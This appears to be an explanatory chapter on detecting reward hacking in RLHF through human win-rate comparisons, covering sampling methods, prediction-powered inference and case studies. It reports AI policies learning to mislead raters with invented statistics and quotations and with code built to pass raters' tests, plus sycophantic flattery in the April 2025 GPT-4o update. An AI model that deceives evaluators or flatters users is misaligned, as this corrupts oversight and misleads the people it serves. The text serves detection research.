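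Seven attempts to produce a reward-hacking policy through reinforcement learning failed. The author then trained the model to imitate a script that collected yellow tiles for four turns before trying to solve the puzzle. The resulting policy passed certification, with a true score 0.051 below the starting model's. The author later discovered that the two had played with different hidden words, which added noise to the comparison. The policy's weights had not been saved. Two new policies, trained with the same recipe and tested on matched words, differed from the starting model by −0.002 and +0.002. The author withdrew the certification and attributed the original result to the winner's curse.

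That explanation is likely but not certain. The replications tested the training recipe, which can produce a different policy each time it is run. The original policy's weights no longer exist, so nobody can check whether it was worse.

A later policy, trained on a modified script, passed the improved test on 200 matched words. Its proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527, while its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. This decline is smaller than the one that disappeared, so it also needs a second training run. The policy did better than the starting model on about 36 per cent of words, worse on 35 per cent and equally well on 29 per cent. Its win rate was just over 50 per cent, so the sign rule would not flag it, even though its mean true score fell.

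Pairing the prompts makes these errors less common. If a team finds a flag by searching through many checkpoints, it should retest that checkpoint on new prompts and report only the new win rate, as it should when choosing a best checkpoint.

### The wrong prompts

Suppose a policy wins 56 per cent of comparisons with the reference policy on ordinary questions and 20 per cent on programming questions. If 5 per cent of the test prompts involve programming, its overall win rate is about 54 per cent. If 30 per cent of users' prompts do, its win rate in actual use is about 45 per cent, so it passes the test but is worse for its users than the reference policy. Collecting 10,000 judgements on the same mix of test prompts would make the team almost certain of the wrong answer.

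To correct the mix, the team can divide prompts into types, or strata, estimate a win rate for each, and weight it by that type's share of actual use:

w = Σ (share of type k in use) · (win rate on type k).

Stratifying also lets a team collect extra judgements where it expects trouble. If medical questions make up 10 per cent of use, a random sample of 400 prompts contains about 40 of them, which gives their win rate an interval of about ±15 points. Sampling 150 medical prompts and 250 others narrows that to ±8, while the interval for the overall win rate widens only from about ±5 to ±5.6. If the team raises a separate flag for each type of prompt, it is again running several tests and needs a stricter threshold for each.

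Strata work only for differences the team anticipated. The test should therefore still include a random sample of current prompts, weighted by actual use, even when the team adds prompts of particular types.

### Answers that the trained policy did not write

The answers can also come from the wrong source. Teams often test a reward model on a stored set of prompts and answers, and many try to remove its known biases, such as a preference for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that testing on such a set cannot always show whether the repair worked. They call the distribution of stored prompts and answers the audit distribution.

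Their theorem concerns four possible outcomes of training with the repaired reward instead of the original one:

| | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward higher** | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| **True reward lower** | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

In bias substitution, the policy stops exploiting one feature during training and starts exploiting another, such as a confident tone. The theorem is that there are four reference policies with identical audit data that lead to four different outcomes after training. No score calculated from the audit data, including accuracy and win rates on the stored answers, can then distinguish the outcomes, even if the true reward of every stored answer is known.

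The proof uses answers whose features are normally distributed. Suppose the original reward pays c₁ for each unit of length and c₂ for each unit of confidence. With a KL penalty of strength β, training shifts the policy's mean confidence by

( c₁ · Cov(length, confidence) + c₂ · Var(confidence) ) / β,

where the covariance and variance are those of the reference policy's answers. Take c₁ and β as 1. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, removing the reward for length raises mean confidence by 0.5. If the two features are uncorrelated, it leaves confidence unchanged. Stored answers from another source have their own covariance and do not reveal which case applies.

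The theorem assumes that each prompt gets a single answer and that training finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. It also assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's answers and that features do not duplicate one another. Real training only approximates these conditions. But whether the result applies to the human win rate depends on the assumption that the audit distribution stays fixed while the reference policy, and therefore the trained policy, varies.

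Fresh comparisons do not meet that assumption, because their answers come from the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover policy-level evaluations such as Chatbot Arena. They also prove that a team can tell the four outcomes apart if it measures the true reward and all relevant features on answers from both the policy trained with the original reward and the one trained with the repaired reward.

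The impossibility result therefore does not apply to comparing a policy's current answers with its reference's, but it does apply if a team reuses comparisons of an older model's answers to approve a new reward model. Fresh comparisons also have a narrower purpose than the theorem's classification. A win rate against the starting policy does not show whether repairing the reward helped, because a policy trained with the repaired reward may beat the starting policy and still lose to one trained with the original reward. The win rate also does not identify which features have changed.

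An experiment in the same paper shows why it helps to measure those features. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and added a length penalty. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Anyone who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have thought the penalty had worked.

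### Combining a few human judgements with many model judgements

Prediction-powered inference reduces the need for human judgements by having a model judge score many pairs and using a smaller human sample to correct its bias. Let h be the human result on a pair (1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss) and g the judge's result on the same pair. With L pairs that have both results and U pairs that have only the judge's, the estimated win rate is

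ŵ = λ · (mean of g over the U pairs) + mean of (h − λg) over the L pairs.

If λ is 1, the estimate is the judge's win rate plus the average amount by which human judgements differ from the judge's. If λ is 0, it is the ordinary human win rate. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however biased the judge is, if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same population.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons of translation systems. The variance is smallest when

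λ = Cov(h, g) / [ (1 + L/U) · Var(g) ],

and it then equals

( Var(h) / L ) · [ 1 − r² · U/(L + U) ],

where r is the correlation between human and judge results. If U is much larger than L, the share of human labels saved is about r². A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40 per cent. In resampling experiments on data from machine-translation competitions, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that this prediction closely tracked the actual savings.

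Savings on open-ended preferences may be much smaller. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34 per cent of about 55,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. If there are no ties and the model and the people each split their votes about evenly, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of only about 13 per cent. The paper tries to improve on this by training a classifier to predict where the model will agree with people and using the model's choices only there.

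Human disagreement also limits how many labels a judge can save. A judge given only the prompt and the answers can predict raters' shared preferences, but not one rater's idiosyncratic choice. If each pair has one human vote, r² can't exceed the correlation between two raters' votes on the same pair. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.46 if votes split evenly overall. Even a perfect judge could then save at most about 46 per cent of the labels.

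Even a modest reduction in the number of human labels needed can change whether a policy is flagged. Suppose people prefer the policy in 182 of 400 pairs, or 45.5 per cent. The interval runs from 40.6 to 50.4, which includes 50, so the sign rule does not flag the policy. The judge prefers the policy in 60 per cent of the same pairs and in 59 per cent of another 4,000. The judge's preferences alone would suggest a clear improvement. With a correlation of 0.37 between human and judge preferences, λ is about 0.34 and the combined estimate is 45.2 per cent, with an interval from 40.6 to 49.7. The sign rule now flags the policy, partly because the interval is narrower and partly because the 400 labelled pairs were slightly more favourable to the policy than the rest.

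People have to label outputs from the current checkpoint, because a judge's bias can change as the policy learns which outputs the judge scores highly. They also have to label a random sample, because the ordinary formula doesn't apply if they check only the pairs that look suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, and develops a version for rankings where the plan does depend on them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* combines the approach with continuous checking, and uses the model's judgements to choose which items people should audit.

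## When human judges make the same errors as the reward model

A larger sample brings the measured win rate closer to the true one, but that helps only if people's choices reflect quality. A reward model learns from human choices, so it can also learn the mistakes behind them. If raters like confident answers whether or not they are right, the reward model will probably score confidence highly, and training will make the policy sound more confident. Raters then prefer the policy's answers because they sound confident, which is also why the reward model scores them highly.

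Suppose training lowers true quality by 0.5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale but makes the answers 1.5 points more appealing to both the raters and the reward model. The reward model then scores the policy's answers one point above the reference's and predicts a win rate of 73 per cent. People also choose the policy's answer 73 per cent of the time, so neither the sign rule nor the gap rule flags the policy. Judges who did not share the error would choose it only 38 per cent of the time. Collecting more judgements from the same people would only make the 73 per cent estimate more precise.

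### An experiment with an answer key

To observe this failure, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know and the raters do not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of a problem's unit tests, an average of 34 per problem.

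The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on earlier human ratings of answers and arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they studied how raters checked programs. Because raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

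That reward correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49). A team with an answer key can make the same comparison for its own reward model. If it finds a similar result, the raters and the reward may share errors.

The raters were 35 freelancers for question answering, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students for programming, who had ten minutes and could run the code. For each task, they judged the starting model's and the trained policy's answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had written each answer. They earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the change in approval in percentage points and all other results in per cent.

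| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, task-specific reward model** | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| **Questions, general reward model** | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| **Programming, two simplest tests** | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than chance.

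Wen and colleagues asked for a verdict on each answer, not a choice between two, but the result translates into a win rate. If a rater prefers an approved answer to a rejected one and treats other pairs as ties, then

win rate = 50% + ½ · (policy's approval − starting model's approval).

The three policies would have win rates of about 53, 55 and 57 per cent. A team without the answer key would see that reward had risen and that human judges preferred the trained policies more than half the time, and would conclude that training had worked. These policies don't meet the narrow definition of reward hacking, because correctness stayed level instead of falling, but they would also have passed the sign rule if correctness had dropped by a few points.

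One pair of programs shows how a rater can favour a worse answer. The starting model's program had a clear structure and passed 58.3 per cent of the problem's unit tests, but it failed the first test that the rater wrote. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the unit tests and had tangled nested loops that the rater could not follow, but it passed every test the rater tried. On the reading task, the trained policy was better than the starting model at inventing statistics and quotations that seemed to support its answer.

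The raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. A few gullible people can't account for the result, because the error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting.

### Faults in the training set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems with this experiment while trying to build on it, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. In their check, GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it,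 so training could improve little except how persuasively the policy argued.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and a few other changes. The learned reward rose as before, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original run, accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent, which is chance level for two options.

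They conclude that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking in the original run, but their own control experiment doesn't support that. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return. The missing text clearly prevented the policy from learning the task. It is still unclear whether it also caused the drop in accuracy or whether the older model did.

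The objection is weaker for programming. The experiment's code cut off about 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. The original paper mentioned neither choice, and anyone who reads it as evidence about standard RLHF needs to know about both.

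The critique mainly affects how often this failure is likely to occur, and the detector would still miss it when it does. Regardless of how the policy came to write its arguments, the raters had the full passage and still approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the figures for approval and error come from one experiment with 45 raters.

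### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar failure in ChatGPT. It released an update to the product's underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines such sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make responses look preferable without improving them, which is close to the failure this section describes.

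The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

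A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and three points higher on user feedback. If feedback has 20 per cent of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.2 points. If feedback has 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training starts to push the policy the other way. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published no weights.)

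Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small share of users also tried the new model in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. OpenAI uses these tests to look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results suggested that users liked the update. Its in-house testers had not specifically reported sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

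OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the detector's terms, the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI fell back to, was the reference policy, and the A/B test was the human comparison. The test did not flag a problem, partly because the update had added thumbs ratings to the reward, and thumbs ratings were also among the results OpenAI examined in its A/B tests.

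The expert testers came closest to warning of the problem. OpenAI doesn't say whether they compared the two versions blind or whether most of them preferred the old one, so their concern can't be converted into a win rate. A comparison of the two versions' answers would have been more likely to catch the problem if the raters had known OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and if the prompts had included risky plans, angry messages and requests for reassurance, where flattery and good advice differ most.

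User feedback after the full release also contributed to the reversal, so users as a group could detect the fault. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may like an answer at first but find the same kind of answer irritating after many conversations. The wider release also exposed the model to more people and more kinds of request, and OpenAI published no figures that would separate these explanations.

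### A Llama 4 variant on Chatbot Arena

A dispute over a public ranking arose the same month. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April and reported a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for "an experimental chat version". The downloadable model was a different version.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, it said that Meta should have made clearer that this was a model customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expects of developers. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions.

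Later that spring, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena. In remarks that Willison also quoted, Zuckerberg answered that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that they had not tuned the released version that way.

The votes therefore favoured the customised, experimental version of Maverick over the released one by a wide margin. That alone doesn't show that the experimental version's answers were worse. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* provides some evidence about what voters were rewarding. LMArena used a language model to classify the tone of answers, and estimated each model's strength with tone, emojis, length and formatting held equal. The experimental Maverick dropped in rank, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

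In the raw votes, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 63.7 per cent of the time, and positive ones beat neutral ones 58.6 per cent of the time. Length and formatting explain part of this advantage. When LMArena included them in its regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone fell by about a third, from 0.042 to 0.029. LMArena also warns that the analysis is observational, so better answers may tend to sound more positive.

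Selection could have added to the advantage. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. They argue that developers who can test many variants and publish only the best score get inflated rankings. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena with those of the companies they criticise.

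Part of the advantage from picking the best-scoring variant is luck, as with checkpoints, and fresh votes would remove that part. The part that comes from selecting a tone voters like would remain, because the new voters would probably like it too. Singh and colleagues also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that resembles the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. That gain could combine real improvement with a closer fit to voters' tastes.

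The GPT-4o case is the stronger evidence of a shared error, because the developer decided that the previous version was better. Nobody has published the learned reward for the experimental Maverick, or a comparison of the two versions' factual accuracy. Whether the experimental version's success counts as reward hacking depends on whether a cheerful tone is part of what makes an answer good.

### Whose preference counts

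For many requests, there is a strong case for treating human preference as the standard. No birthday poem is objectively best, and an expert who marks down a cheerful answer may only be substituting one taste for another. Arena's earlier analysis of formatting and length, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, accepts that how a model says something is a legitimate part of human preference. Users also know things that raters and experts do not, such as what they need the answer for.

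Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in the same interview. He said that benchmarks often test uses that ordinary people don't have, so Meta steers by the value people report and by their revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows they want). He also described many benchmarks as easy to game. For him, visitors' votes on a ranking site and the behaviour of people using a product are different kinds of evidence, even though both express human preferences.

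One argument for checking preferences against facts is that people can prefer something that doesn't serve their own goals. Someone who approves a faulty program still wants a program that works. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study were paid more for correct verdicts, so they failed by their own standard when they approved a wrong answer, and overruling them doesn't impose an outsider's values.

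This suggests testing many disputed cases by asking whether people would keep their preference after learning the relevant facts. Someone who likes a friendly tone will usually still like it after learning that a plainer answer was equally accurate, so that preference should count. But if people prefer an answer because of a statistic, they will usually stop preferring it once they learn that the model invented the statistic. Flattery is harder to classify because some people enjoy praise they know is empty, and may do so even when it leads them to a bad decision.

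The choice between users and paid raters matters too. Chandna and colleagues see optimising for user feedback as importantly different from the usual practice of optimising for paid annotators' feedback, and consider misleading behaviour well established only when optimising for user feedback. The difference is plausible for flattery. A paid rater gets no pleasure from praise for a stranger's business plan and may notice that the plan is bad, while the person who wrote it is in a worse position to judge. But paid raters are more likely to miss that an answer doesn't fit the user's situation, and the freelancers who read the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study show that paid raters can also be fooled about facts.

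A person's immediate and considered judgements can also differ. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which still relies on users' judgement but measures it later. It also promised to give expert testers more influence over releases. These two standards would conflict if users remained happy with a model that experts considered harmful, and OpenAI would then have to choose between them.

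A team can reduce such arguments by deciding, before the comparison, whose judgement to rely on for each kind of prompt. Users' choices make sense for tone and creative writing, answer keys for facts and code, and qualified reviewers for medical or legal advice. If the team averages these into one win rate, more charming responses can offset a loss in accuracy.

### Different raters

Hiring raters who did not supply the reward model's training data helps only if they don't share its errors. In the opening example, the reward model overrates the policy by 1.5 points and true quality has fallen by 0.5. If the new raters share a fraction f of the error, the policy's lead in their eyes is

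lead = −0.5 + 1.5 · f.

The lead is negative only when f is below one third, so the sign rule works only with raters who are free of most of the error. The gap rule is more sensitive. At f = 2/3, the new raters choose the policy 62 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 73, and that 11-point shortfall is a reason to investigate. A new group of raters is therefore most useful if the team also compares the raters' choices with the reward model's predictions.

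Raters from a different crowd may be just as easy to mislead. Wen and colleagues' general reward model learned from visitors to Chatbot Arena, while their raters were freelancers whom the team had hired and screened. The share of wrong answers that raters approved still rose sharply. People who work quickly and without special knowledge are likely to rely on the same cues wherever they are recruited. The expert testers at OpenAI differed from ordinary users in knowledge and purpose, which is probably why some of them reacted differently.

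### More time and access to sources

The reading task shows why access to a source isn't enough. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the raters had only three minutes, and they used all of that time. They could look up a quotation, but had little chance of noticing that it came from the wrong context or that the rest of the passage contradicted it.

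With enough time, people can answer these questions. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the answer key. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' time limit, so it is unknown how much of the rise in errors extra time would have prevented.

At 20 minutes each, 400 slow judgements take 133 hours, compared with 20 hours for quick ones at three minutes each. A team can save time by collecting quick judgements on every pair and slow ones on a random subset. The formula that combines human and model judgements works here too, with the slow judgement as h and the quick one as g. If judges favour the policy in quick judgements but not in slow ones, the team has found an error that its usual sample would have missed.

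Access to sources may matter more for the reward model than for the raters. Chandna and colleagues' policy became much more accurate only when training used the full passages. When the reward model can check answers against the source, the policy earns less reward for false ones.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A team can measure the raters as well as the policy by adding some tasks with known answers to the human sample. The most useful figure is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, because a rise means the policy's mistakes have become more convincing. About 70 wrong answers from each of the two models are enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 41 to 65 per cent, as in the first row of the table, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The raters must not know which tasks have answer keys, or they will take more care with those.

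When answers can be checked, correctness can also replace the flawed reward. Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness, which improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less than it had under the flawed reward. But on the reading task, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward depended only on the answer. Raters often chose "unsure" even though the policy was right more often, so human approval can understate an improvement for much the same reason that it can hide a decline.

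The same study tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and needs no human raters. In earlier work, this kind of probe had detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the policies trained by ordinary RLHF.

Good results on checkable tasks don't rule out faults that those tasks don't test. The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add such evaluations to its release process. Some sycophancy can be checked. For example, a team can ask a model the same factual question twice, once from a user who believes the right answer and once from a user who believes a wrong one, and count how often the model changes its answer to match the user's belief. Questions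 such as whether to quit a job or confront a relative have no answer key, so a team still has to rely on well-chosen human judges for those.
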